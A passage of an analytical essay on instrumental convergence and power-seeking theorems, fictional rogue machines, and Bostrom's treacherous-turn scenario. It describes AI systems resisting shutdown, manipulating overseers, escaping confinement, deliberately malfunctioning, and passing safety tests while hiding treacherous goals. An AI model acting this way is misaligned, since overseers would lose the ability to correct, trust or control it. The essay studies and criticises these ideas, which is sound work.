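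Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad options. If they accept the conclusion, the danger can easily be remedied by telling machines about Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent would see that all the dreams are much alike and value them about equally, they can no longer rely on counting outcomes, because three outcomes that are much alike might also deserve no more weight than one.

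The reply that the dreams are all alike seems right, and it weakens the argument from counting. Dreamland is also not much of a remedy, because an agent that wants paperclips would find all six dreams as worthless as being off, and adding a million more would not change that. But the agent's reason to avoid shutdown comes from wanting paperclips, and it would be just as good if the world outside Dreamland offered only one outcome with paperclips. The number of outcomes matters only if we have no idea what the agent wants.

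Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which isn't the same as disempowering humanity. An agent that wanted to save the whales would have a reason to avoid shutdown, but perhaps none to disempower humanity. In the model, power means only being well placed to pursue one's goals, whatever they are. He grants that a machine already set on taking over would resist being switched off, which answers people who expect to stop it that way. But this doesn't explain why the machine would want to take over. Preserving options may even be a reason not to disempower humanity, since a world without people has fewer agents to interact with and so perhaps fewer options.

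Thorstad's remaining objection is to the shuffling itself, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. If training shapes an agent's values even roughly as upbringing shapes a person's, the shuffles are not equally likely, and we can learn little about what the agent will do by counting them. Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful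 power-seeking.

### What training leaves open

A count would be more informative if it included only goals that a trained agent might have. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to do this by considering only reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is the game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit the training perfectly. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

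Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or keep running. In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. If its goal makes shutdown the best choice, shutdown must therefore have a higher reward than any of those states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states makes it better to keep running, because the agent can then collect the higher reward repeatedly. The swap affects only states that the agent never encountered in training, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one did.

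With *n* states to revisit, there are *n* such swaps, and each produces a different goal. For every goal that favours shutting down, at least *n* others favour staying on, so their share is at least *n* / (*n* + 1). This is 75% for three such states, the same share as in the count of 24, and 99% for 99 states. A more patient agent values repeated visits more, so more states qualify and the share rises.

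This answers the objection about shuffling better than the original theorems could, because it excludes the goals that training has ruled out. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks evenly among the remaining goals, which is one of the assumptions they would like others to relax. CoinRun gives some reason to doubt it, since the agent learned a simple unintended goal closely related to the intended one, rather than an arbitrary set of values for places it had never seen. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't reach any state from training once it is in the new situation. If it had already practised accepting shutdown in training, the rewards for shutdown states could no longer be swapped freely, and the proof would not apply.

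### Goals drawn at random

Gallow sets training aside and grants the assumption most favourable to the convergence thesis, that the desires of a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, are drawn at random from all possible desires. The draw favours no outcome over any other, makes each outcome as likely to satisfy Sia by a given amount above the average as by the same amount below it, and treats desires about different outcomes as independent. If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to choose either, even if one is exterminating humanity and the other is dancing the Macarena. This is because any set of desires that favours one act has an equally likely mirror image that favours the other.

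Gallow finds that when Sia has more acts to choose from, or further choices to make later, she is biased in three ways. First, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to many different outcomes has an expected value near the middle, because the good outcomes and the bad ones cancel out. A more predictable act is more often very good or very bad by her standards, and so is more often her best option. The bias can be slight. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances that she chooses each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

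Sia is also more likely to preserve her desires in many simple cases, as Bostrom expected. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler's paper on whether an agent has reason to keep its goals, challenges this result.

Sia, Gallow's imagined agent with random desires, is also biased towards choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can either take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine others, and she loses nothing by waiting. If she cares only about which prize she gets, she will wait nine times out of ten. This agrees with the theorem of Turner and colleagues about keeping options open. But Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one of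 her possible plans begins with the safe option and the rest begin with playing, so with random desires she is more likely to pull the trigger.

Even if a bias toward an act is real, the act may still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will choose either. Similarly, Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

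A reader of Gallow's draft objected that none of his examples let Sia improve her later position, which is the whole point of seeking power. The reader proposed a world with a million time steps, in which Sia could acquire technology and resources early and use them afterwards, and thought that most random desires would lead her to do so. Gallow replied that more plans in that world begin with acquiring power, which would bias Sia towards it, but that those plans also leave more to chance, which would bias her against it. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

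In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) answers him without drawing goals at random. Clark argues that any goal that takes time to achieve gives an agent an incentive to persist, however probable that goal was. The argument is correct and covers most tasks anyone would give a machine, but it leaves out goals that someone else could finish and goals that shutdown would serve. Clark concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The agent might value another hour of operation, but not enough to resist shutdown.

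### When power is nearly absolute

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a version of the thesis that relies on fewer assumptions. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, with branches for its choices and for chance events, and counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent can usually get the results of its own death by doing nothing. The fit is imperfect for an agent that cares whether it exists, a possibility Gallow allows for.

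Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals will prefer. His proof compares two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, giving that outcome a probability of 3/12.

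| | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome but one | 1 | 11/12 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The numbers are the agent's chances of getting an outcome it likes. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants help reaching the best. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the goal, and can't be predicted without some information about goals.

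The problem disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It could then secure whatever it wanted, so no other position could be better for it. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and that agents may run large risks to get it if the alternative is having very little influence. The convergence thesis therefore predicts more about a superintelligence with a good chance of controlling everything than about a machine in a world of many competing powers. In such a world, seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things the agent may want. Bostrom's informal version of the thesis was strongest in the same conditions. Tarsney does not argue that real systems will have random goals, and he leaves open that training will make them uninterested in power.

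He also leaves open whether one agent's power reduces another's. If friends ordering a pizza will all defer to anyone with a strong opinion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. They come into conflict only when they want different things and won't defer.

### The region where people live

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which predates these debates, models the conflict over resources directly. It divides the universe into regions. The agent values the final state of some regions and may be indifferent to others, and it can use resources taken from one region to do more elsewhere. The paper proves that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and can profitably take resources from it that would improve its results elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. Even an agent that cares about the region leaves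 it alone only if that concern outweighs the gain. This is the same comparison as between *C* and *G* in the earlier model of when an agent would attack.

Their toy example is a universe made of bits, in which an agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit, destroying it to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose that people live in a region the agent doesn't value, and that their lives depend on the pattern of 0s and 1s there. As long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to convert, the agent burns all of that region except for at most one bit. If it does value the region, it turns the bits into 1s or burns them for energy to use elsewhere. The pattern is lost either way, because the agent values the number of 1s and not their arrangement.

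Benson-Tilsen and Soares dispute some writers' argument that a superintelligence would leave people alone because space contains far more resources than the Earth. They reply that a larger supply elsewhere is no reason to ignore a smaller one that is still worth collecting. In their model, the agent trades only while trade brings it more than force would, which is their reply to others who had argued that a superintelligence would prefer to trade. Both replies assume an agent that can carry out the best available strategy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their results may reveal little about which strategies a limited machine would find.

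### People, lies and confinement

In the shutdown models, shutting down is one of the agent's own actions, so nobody else presses a button and the agent can refuse without a struggle. The bit universe represents people only as a pattern in a region, which they never try to defend. Any other agents in that model are part of the environment, whose responses the machine can already predict.

Clark gives people a larger role, as overseers who can override the agent's goal. An agent that wants everyone to flourish can't serve that goal by destroying humanity, but it might still gain by manipulating its overseers. If the goal adds up the welfare of 8 billion people equally, and 800 of them hold the override, then even reducing those 800 to zero welfare would lower the total by only one ten-millionth. The argument assumes that the harm is limited to the overseers and that the agent sees no value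 in being corrected. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason to leave them free to do so. The calculation also counts manipulation only as a loss of welfare, and doesn't describe how the agent would win anyone over or whether it could.

Turner and colleagues mention that a physically restrained person has little power. A machine confined to a box has little power in the same sense, because it can reach few states. If it had one chance to leave, and the futures outside included a copy of those inside, leaving would be at least as good as staying for most reward functions. But in their model, leaving would be an ordinary action, whereas in stories it usually depends on whether the machine can persuade a guard to help.

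None of these models includes lying. To add it, a modeller would have to include an operator with beliefs and specify how the machine's statements change them. Whether lying then kept the machine's options open would depend on how the modeller described the operator, and the theorems don't show which description is realistic.

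## Machines in novels and films

Novelists and screenwriters start with a machine that talks to people, which the theorems leave out, and then work out its motives. The works below range from a 1947 magazine story to a 2025 film. For each, one can ask what the machine wants, whether it could ever have enough, why people are harmed, whether the machine deceives, manipulates or coerces them, and how it escapes their control.

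### Protection without a limit

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), the machines have a goal that sounds kind. One brain on the planet Wing IV controls a vast number of small black robots called humanoids, whose Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They open a shop in a town where a man named Underhill sells clumsier robots. Their brochure shows a woman bent over a stove, then relaxing while a humanoid waits on her. They offer each household a free trial, then ask the owners to sign over their property in exchange for permanent service. When Underhill refuses, a humanoid gently tells him that he has no choice, because human businesses are no longer necessary.

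The humanoids can never finish this duty, since anyone who can still drive a car or light a stove can still get hurt. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented them, and much of the story is his account of what they did on his planet. They ruled out most active sports, banned science because laboratories can produce dangerous things, and put every means of suicide out of reach. If people were still unhappy, the humanoids made them happy with brain surgery, drugs and hypnosis.

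The Directive also requires obedience, but the humanoids drop obedience when it conflicts with protection. Sledge had written in a clause that barred them from touching him, hindering him or entering a place where he was unless he asked. When he changed his mind about the Directive and went to alter the machinery that held it, they ignored the clause, overpowered him and put him on a ship. Bostrom would call this goal-content integrity, though the humanoids never had to work out for themselves that they should keep their goal. Sledge had lived through two catastrophic wars and no longer trusted people, so he designed the central brain to protect the Directive from human meddling, and it made no exception for him.

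The humanoids hardly deceive anyone. Their sales methods are manipulative, and their surgery bypasses a person's judgement completely, but they announce what they are doing and why. The people are the ones who have to lie, as Underhill does when a humanoid finds him outside his own locked workshop. He has gone there to steal his tools for a weapon Sledge is building, but he pretends he is only looking around. The weapon fails, the humanoids operate on Sledge, and he comes back saying he is happy.

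Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, proposes a rule that would spare people this sort of service. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, a machine evaluates each possible action by adding up weighted changes in three things: the health of everyone affected, their well-being, and the condition of the machine's own mind. It may take any action whose total isn't negative. Fisher decided against requiring a positive total because he thought that could lead to a society of "benevolent, but ultimately suffocating" helpers.

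Fisher's rule removes the endless duty, so a humanoid following it could let people open their own doors. But the rule allows a takeover as readily as restraint, unless its measure of well-being includes freedom. If the measure counted only injuries and reported happiness, the rule would permit the brain surgery. Two of Fisher's other suggestions describe the humanoids uncomfortably well. He would build AIs as a single mind with many replaceable bodies, so that losing a body would not threaten it, and he would make them treasure people. He adds, though, that we wouldn't want them to put us in a zoo or a care home.

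Isaac Asimov's robots have more rules than the humanoids. Under his three laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), computers called the Machines manage the world economy. Small things have started to go wrong. World Steel has overproduced, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices that several of the people responsible belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of deliberately ignoring the Machines' instructions and wants to outlaw the group.

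Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him he has it backwards. The Machines work for humanity as a whole, so for them the first law forbids harm to humanity. Economic upheaval harms humanity, and its most likely cause would be the destruction of the Machines. Their first priority is therefore to preserve themselves, "for us", and they are quietly easing their opponents out of positions of influence. Their self-preservation is an instrumental goal, derived from their duty to humanity rather than from the law that requires robots to protect themselves. Omohundro argued for self-preservation as an instrumental goal 58 years later.

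Byerley points out that an executive can disobey the Machine. Calvin replies that it allows for each act of disobedience in its next answer. If a manager always orders a tenth less steel than the Machine recommends, for instance, it can raise its recommendation to compensate. He then orders the amount it wanted, believing that he has used his own judgement. When Byerley asked a Machine about the errors, it answered that the matter "admits of no explanation". He took this to mean that no explanation existed. Calvin thinks it meant that the Machine would not give one, because people would be unhappy to learn how thoroughly it was directing them.

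Byerley objects that Calvin doesn't really know any of this, and he is right. She calls it a guess based on a lifetime with robots, and her theory could explain almost any mistake a Machine made. Someone who sees only that the canal is late can't tell whether the computer is faulty or is managing him. Asimov keeps the harm small. A factory owner loses his factory but gets another job, because the Machines may hurt an individual only slightly, and only for the sake of a greater number. Byerley finds the prospect of Machines in control horrible, while Calvin wonders whether it is wonderful. The Machines gained that control without a fight because people willingly handed over the economy.

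### Missiles and secrets

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer inside the Rocky Mountains control of its nuclear weapons to prevent war. The designers, led by Charles Forbin, make the installation impregnable so that no enemy or nervous general can interfere. In the film, Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The merged system then takes control of the world.

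Colossus's goal of preventing war is open-ended, though it sounds bounded because a year without war seems like a success. The goal has no end date, and any independent government might start a war some day, so there is always a little more risk to remove, and Colossus removes it by ruling everyone.

Colossus has almost no need to lie, because it can destroy a city if people disobey. It coerces them openly and explains its reasons. It comes closest to deceit when it keeps quiet while technicians try to disable its missiles under cover of routine maintenance, then detonates warheads to punish them. Forbin, by contrast, has to pretend that he and a colleague are lovers so that the machine will let them meet unobserved.

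An astronaut with a screwdriver can disconnect HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery* in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Two astronauts, Bowman and Poole, are awake, and three more are hibernating. HAL reports that part of the antenna is about to fail, but the astronauts test the part and find nothing wrong. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It then kills Poole and the three sleepers and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship.

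Stanley Kubrick's film 2001: A Space Odyssey and Arthur C. Clarke's books give different accounts of why the computer HAL acts against its crew. In the film, HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important for the crew to jeopardise, and that it knows they were planning to disconnect it. As Bowman removes its memory, it says it is afraid. Nobody explains its false report about the antenna. After HAL has stopped working, a recorded briefing reveals that it was the only one on board who knew the real purpose of the voyage.

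In Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, that secret causes HAL's errors. HAL was built to handle information truthfully, but its orders require it to hide the truth from the people it works with. The conflict makes it behave neurotically, and it begins to make mistakes. When HAL is threatened with disconnection, it believes it will die, because it has never slept and does not know that anyone can wake up again. In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer reaches much the same diagnosis.

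Fisher lists *2001* among the films in which an AI's fear of death drives the plot, and later mentions HAL's breakdown as an example of what contradictory rules can do. How to prevent a similar failure depends on the cause. If contradictory rules were the cause, mission control should have told the crew the truth. If HAL was afraid of dying, Fisher's suggestion of reliable backups would help, because a machine confident of being restarted has little reason to fear being turned off. But if HAL simply wanted to complete the mission, neither remedy is enough, because even a short shutdown would leave the mission to people HAL considered less reliable.

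### Machines that need somebody to open a door

Wintermute, in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), comes closest to the plot of an AI recruiting people who don't understand what they are working for. A rich family owns Wintermute. The founder's wife had two AIs built and gave Wintermute a compulsion to unite with the other. The law limits how far AIs can grow, an international police force enforces the limit, and hardware locks keep Wintermute from removing it alone. Somebody has to open the locks by speaking a password that Wintermute is built not to know.

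Wintermute hires a crew. It finds Corto, a soldier whose mind collapsed after a disastrous mission, and builds a new personality on what is left of him. Under the name Armitage, Corto recruits Case, a hacker whose former employers damaged his nervous system so that he could no longer work. Armitage pays for the repair, but also has the surgeons put sacs of slow-release poison in Case's arteries, and promises the remedy once the job is done. Wintermute talks to Case by posing as people he knows. When the police arrest Case, it kills them. Its methods include honest bargaining, blackmail and impersonation, and it picks whichever suits the person.

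At the end of William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the AI Wintermute merges with a second AI, and the hacker Case gets his money. The merged mind does not conquer the world once it is free. It tells Case that ordinary life will go on much as before, and it has begun talking to another of its kind in a different star system. Wintermute's goal, the merger, was bounded, but it still manipulated people a great deal because it could reach that goal only through them and had hardly any concern for their welfare.

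In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), the robot Ava has only one person to manipulate, a young programmer named Caleb. Nathan, who owns a technology company, keeps her in a locked room in his remote house and brings Caleb there to judge whether she has a mind. Ava secretly causes power cuts that stop the cameras, and uses the time to warn Caleb against Nathan and act as if she is falling in love with Caleb. When Caleb learns that Nathan plans to wipe her memory and build a new model, he reprograms the doors to open during a power cut. After Ava gets out, she and another robot kill Nathan, and she leaves Caleb locked in the house.

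Ava had told Caleb that she would like to stand at a busy city crossing and watch people, and in the last scene she is at one. If that is all she wants, her goal is very modest. It is unclear whether she ever liked Caleb, though if she had left him free as a witness, she could have been locked up again. Nathan chose Caleb because he was lonely, and admits that the real test was whether Ava could use him to escape. Fisher observes that the film treats an AI's readiness to do anything to survive as the strongest proof of its intelligence. Nathan set that standard by devising a test that Ava could pass only through manipulation.

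*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) has a far more powerful machine that also needs a door opened. The Entity forges so much online content that people no longer know what to believe. It has human followers inside governments and takes over the nuclear weapons of one country after another. To survive the war it plans, it must first get into a secure data bunker in South Africa, so it tries to bargain with the hero, Ethan Hunt. The heroes use the bunker as bait and trap the Entity on a storage drive. The film gives little reason for the war, so the Entity's final goal is hard to identify, but the heroes can predict that it will try to survive, which lets them catch it.

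### Hatred and panic

AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), is a clear case of a malicious machine. Three military computers, built to fight a world war, join into one mind, AM, which kills everybody except five people. It keeps them alive underground to torture them forever, because it hates people for having made it. Their suffering is AM's goal, so it makes them immortal, which a paperclip maximizer would not spend resources on.

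Skynet, the defence computer in *The Terminator* (1984), attacks people to protect itself, though it is often thought to hate them. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that it came to see all people as a threat, not just the enemy, and decided to exterminate them. In the 1991 sequel, its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia, because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home. Stephen Hawking complained that such films mislead people, since the real risk from AI is competence, not malice. His complaint fits AM better than Skynet, which attacks people because they can switch it off.

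| Machine | Goal | Why people come to harm | How it treats them | How it escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Keep everyone safe and happy (open-ended) | The goal itself | Sales pressure, eviction, brain surgery | Their inventor made them tamper-proof |
| The Machines | The good of humanity (open-ended) | Opponents threaten the Machines | Slanted advice, silence | People already depend on them |
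| Colossus | Prevent war (open-ended) | They resist its rule | Open threats | Its builders made it tamper-proof |
| HAL | Complete a mission (bounded) | Conflicting orders or the threat of shutdown | Concealment, then killing | It runs the ship |
| Wintermute | Merge with another AI (bounded) | They are tools or obstacles | Bargains, blackmail, impersonation | A hired crew opens the locks |
| Ava | Get out (apparently bounded) | They could lock her up again | Apparent affection, then killing | Caleb reprograms the doors |
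| AM | Revenge (open-ended) | Hatred | Torture | It merges with its rivals |
| Skynet | Its own survival (open-ended) | They can switch it off | War | It commands the weapons |

Most of the accomplished deceivers in these works have bounded goals, while the humanoids and Colossus pursue open-ended ones with almost no concealment. This doesn't fit the earlier discussion, where an open-ended goal seemed to be what gives a machine a lasting reason to deceive. But somebody could still stop each of the deceivers. That is true of HAL, Wintermute and Ava, and also of Asimov's Machines, which have an open-ended goal and hide what they are doing. The pattern fits the argument about when lying is useful, but eight machines picked for their variety can't confirm it. Writers may also have made their deceivers vulnerable for the sake of the plot, since a machine with nothing to fear has little reason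 to keep secrets.

### What scholars have counted

Scholars have collected larger samples, but to answer other questions. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They hope for power over others, but fear that the machines providing it will rise up. In Cave and Dihal's scheme, whether a hope turns into its matching fear depends on human control of the AI.

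Stories about deceitful machines belong mostly under uprising, but several of the works above also fit other categories. Williamson's humanoids end work, and their victims suffer more from obsolescence than from any revolt. Cave and Dihal's four pairs describe the range of what people imagine but don't give the proportion of stories in which a machine turns on its makers.

Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues, in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), worked with critics and writers to select 115 fictional AI systems and scored each on nine characteristics. A statistical analysis sorted the systems into four groups: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. Ava clearly belongs with the humanlike characters, whereas Asimov's Machines are closer to infrastructure. Osawa and colleagues chose the 115 systems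 for diversity, so the group sizes are weak evidence of how common each kind of AI is in science fiction as a whole. Neither study was designed to measure how often fictional machines lie, or how many of the machines that lie have goals that can never be completed.

Other counts clearly reflect storytelling conventions rather than forecasts of who will build dangerous machines, or how. In the 142 most influential films featuring AI from 1920 to 2020, Cave, Dihal and two colleagues found 116 characters who create an AI, only nine of them women. Many of the men also work alone, as Nathan does, though scientists consider that an unlikely way to build an advanced AI.

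Engineers seem to prefer friendly fictional robots. Omar Mubin and colleagues searched engineering papers for 21 famous fictional robots and found 121 mentions, of which 60 were utopian in tone, 40 neutral and 21 dystopian. WALL-E, the rubbish-collecting robot from the Pixar film, had 20 mentions and HAL had 15, but the Terminator had only two. Even HAL was sometimes mentioned favourably, and one paper described its own chatbot as regrettably less intelligent than HAL.

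### Can a story be evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is convinced that advanced AI is dangerous, was an early critic of using films to support that view. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that when he raises the subject, people bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if they were historical cases. Authors choose events that make a good story, and they must settle on one outcome, whereas a forecaster can assign probabilities to many. A plot with ten independent turns, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of happening as written, yet every added detail makes it more vivid.

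Yudkowsky argues that a story can mislead people even if they don't believe it. People who start from the Terminator and then correct for its obvious absurdities tend to end up too close to where they started. They may discard the red eyes and the skeleton but still expect a war in which human resistance has a fair chance. Bostrom has described a similar "good-story bias". Hardly anyone makes a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because the characters would have nothing to do. Readers can also err in the other direction, by dismissing an argument because its conclusion reminds them of a film.

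Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of claims made for AI, argues that when scientists speak earnestly of thinking machines, they are drawing on worlds their listeners already know from science fiction. Speaking this way makes very different technologies, from chess programs to protein models, sound like early versions of a single fictional being. She thinks technologists benefit from this familiarity. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces fictional thinking machines back to works such as Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", and Murray Leinster's story "A Logic Named Joe" (1946).

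The science writer Amanda Gefter argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that tales of AI that wants to survive, gather resources and manipulate people reveal more about us than about language models. Some of these stories are reports of real tests, including one in which a model hired a worker to get past a website's check for robots. She accuses the people who retell them of leaving out how much the researchers had prompted the model. She suspects that companies like such stories because a frightening product sounds powerful.

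Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Gefter interviewed, rejects this picture of intelligence, arguing that a person asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the resources in the world. She credits the science fiction writer Ted Chiang with recognizing that the single-minded machine is really modeled on the large corporation, which pursues shareholder value whatever the consequences. On this view, people have projected the corporation's character onto computers.

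The coffee example is a fair criticism of Colossus and of any other fictional machine with one goal and no competing concerns, but it is weaker evidence about whether somebody could build one. Chiang's comparison also supports the other side a little. A corporation is not alive and has no fear of death, yet in his account it will do whatever it takes to avoid being turned off. If that is true, something can defend itself for the sake of a goal without an instinct for survival. One could reply that a corporation consists of people, who do have instincts and who depend on it for their salaries.

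Gefter's most radical argument comes from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. In his view, a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a living body, whose interdependent parts would fall apart if it did not maintain them. A language model's output does nothing to maintain the model, so the model has nothing at stake. If a machine did have such a body, it would put its own survival ahead of anyone's tasks. It might refuse to go to Mars, or put off a job because it was overheating. Gefter concludes that self-preservation cannot be a subgoal, because it would have to be the core goal.

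Di Paolo's argument counts against films in which a computer becomes self-aware and immediately wants to live. It doesn't apply to the convergence thesis, which doesn't require a machine to be attached to life. Fisher begins his essay with his vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charging station without any sign of panic. It maintains itself so that it can clean, without caring about either. Because its makers programmed this behaviour, the example isn't evidence that a machine would discover on its own that it needs to maintain itself, but it does show that self-maintenance can serve another purpose.

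Gefter sees no reason to fear that AIs will develop a will to live and trick or destroy us, unless we tell them to. That exception covers most of these works, in which people more or less tell the machines to do so without realising it. Sledge told the humanoids to guard people from harm and to let nobody interfere, and HAL's superiors gave it a mission and a secret to keep. Mitchell adds that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic things even if it was only playing a role.

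Thought experiments are the philosopher's version of such stories. Erik J. Larson's essay *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) has much the same thesis as Gefter's. According to its summary, we learn less about AI from Bostrom's paperclip maximizer than about our own intuitions and fears. But Larson also recalls that Einstein, at 16, wondered what the world would look like to someone running beside a beam of light, and that this gradually led to special relativity. An imagined case can evidently help us discover that two of our beliefs conflict, though physicists then needed mathematics and experiments to find out which one was wrong.

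Williamson's story supports Gefter's claim about where such tales come from better than any of her own examples. He wrote it just after the Second World War, with the atomic bomb in mind. In a 1991 interview, he said he had only later understood that its emotional force came from his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico. His mother was so frightened of the surroundings that she kept him in a crib for too long, and he felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. She strongly influenced the humanoids. Whatever the story's origins, the wording of "guard men from harm" is enough to show that the instruction has no stopping point.

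The best reason to take fiction seriously is that a story can provide a counterexample to a general claim. If someone claims that any machine built only to protect people must be safe, one coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim, even if it is unlikely. "The Evitable Conflict" is a counterexample to the assumption that people would notice if an economic adviser were steering them, and Clarke's HAL is one to the assumption that an order to keep a secret is harmless as long as the machine is loyal. But no number of stories could settle how often protective machines will go wrong.

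Stories have unstated assumptions too, and a reader can look for them by removing something the plot relies on and seeing how much of the plot is left. If Wintermute could know the password, it would need far fewer people. If Nathan had used two judges who compared notes, Ava might never have left her room. "With Folded Hands" depends on an inventor, Sledge, who works alone on an empty continent, never tests the Directive on even one village, and makes it impossible to change before he has seen what it does. If Sledge had left himself a way to change it, the humanoids would still have had a reason to stop him from using it, but he might have used it first.

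## Stories and scenarios written to illustrate the argument

Williamson, Kubrick and Clarke invented their machines decades before Omohundro and Bostrom set out the convergence thesis. Later writers knew the thesis and wrote stories to illustrate it, and some researchers have published scenarios they consider real possibilities. Many of these stories and scenarios follow a course that Bostrom (2014) described in *Superintelligence*, in which an AI behaves well until people can no longer stop it.

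### Well behaved until it can win

Bostrom's scenario starts with decades of successful AI use. Driverless trucks and military drones sometimes kill people by mistake, investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, and engineers respond by making them smarter. Accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. When a research group tests a machine with general intelligence in a closed environment, it behaves more reassuringly as it becomes more intelligent. By then the people who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and large industries depend on the technology. Once the machine is strong enough, it makes its treacherous turn and strikes without warning.

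An AI that later deceives people may have been sincere at first. In one scenario in *Superintelligence*, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. Its early helpfulness is sincere in the sense that giving helpful answers and earning money is the best plan it can find. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. It has a reason to deceive only from then until it is strong enough to carry out the new plan.

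Bostrom's treacherous AI need not protect itself. If it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has a similar goal, it could malfunction on purpose. The programmers would shut it down, study what went wrong, draw a false but reassuring conclusion, and trust the next system more.

If Bostrom is right, passing a safety test is only weak evidence that an AI is safe. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance their system is treacherous. A safe system always passes their test, and a treacherous one that understands the test passes 95% of the time. When the system passes, the chance that it is treacherous falls only from 10% to about 9.5%. If treacherous systems were clumsy and passed just 20% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2%.

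Engineers learn much more from testing systems that deceive badly than from testing systems that deceive well. If abilities grow gradually, engineers should catch some failed deceptions before they face a successful one. The treacherous turn takes them by surprise only if the AI passes through the clumsy stage quickly, or if they respond to each failure in a way that teaches it to hide better. Without a limit like this, the argument applies too broadly, because any well-behaved system, including those already in use, could be waiting for a chance to turn. Good behaviour could never rule this out, so engineers would need other evidence, such as a reading of the system's goals from its internal workings.

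IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* presents patience as an advantage that writers on AI risk overlook, because a machine that doesn't age can plan over periods that people hardly consider. But waiting is risky for a machine that people might discover or replace. If people had a 5% chance of discovering it each year, it would have only about a 36% chance of staying hidden for 20 years.

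### Bostrom's four stages

*Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his takeover scenario in four stages. Each stage depends on assumptions that a reader could reject.

| Stage | What happens | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
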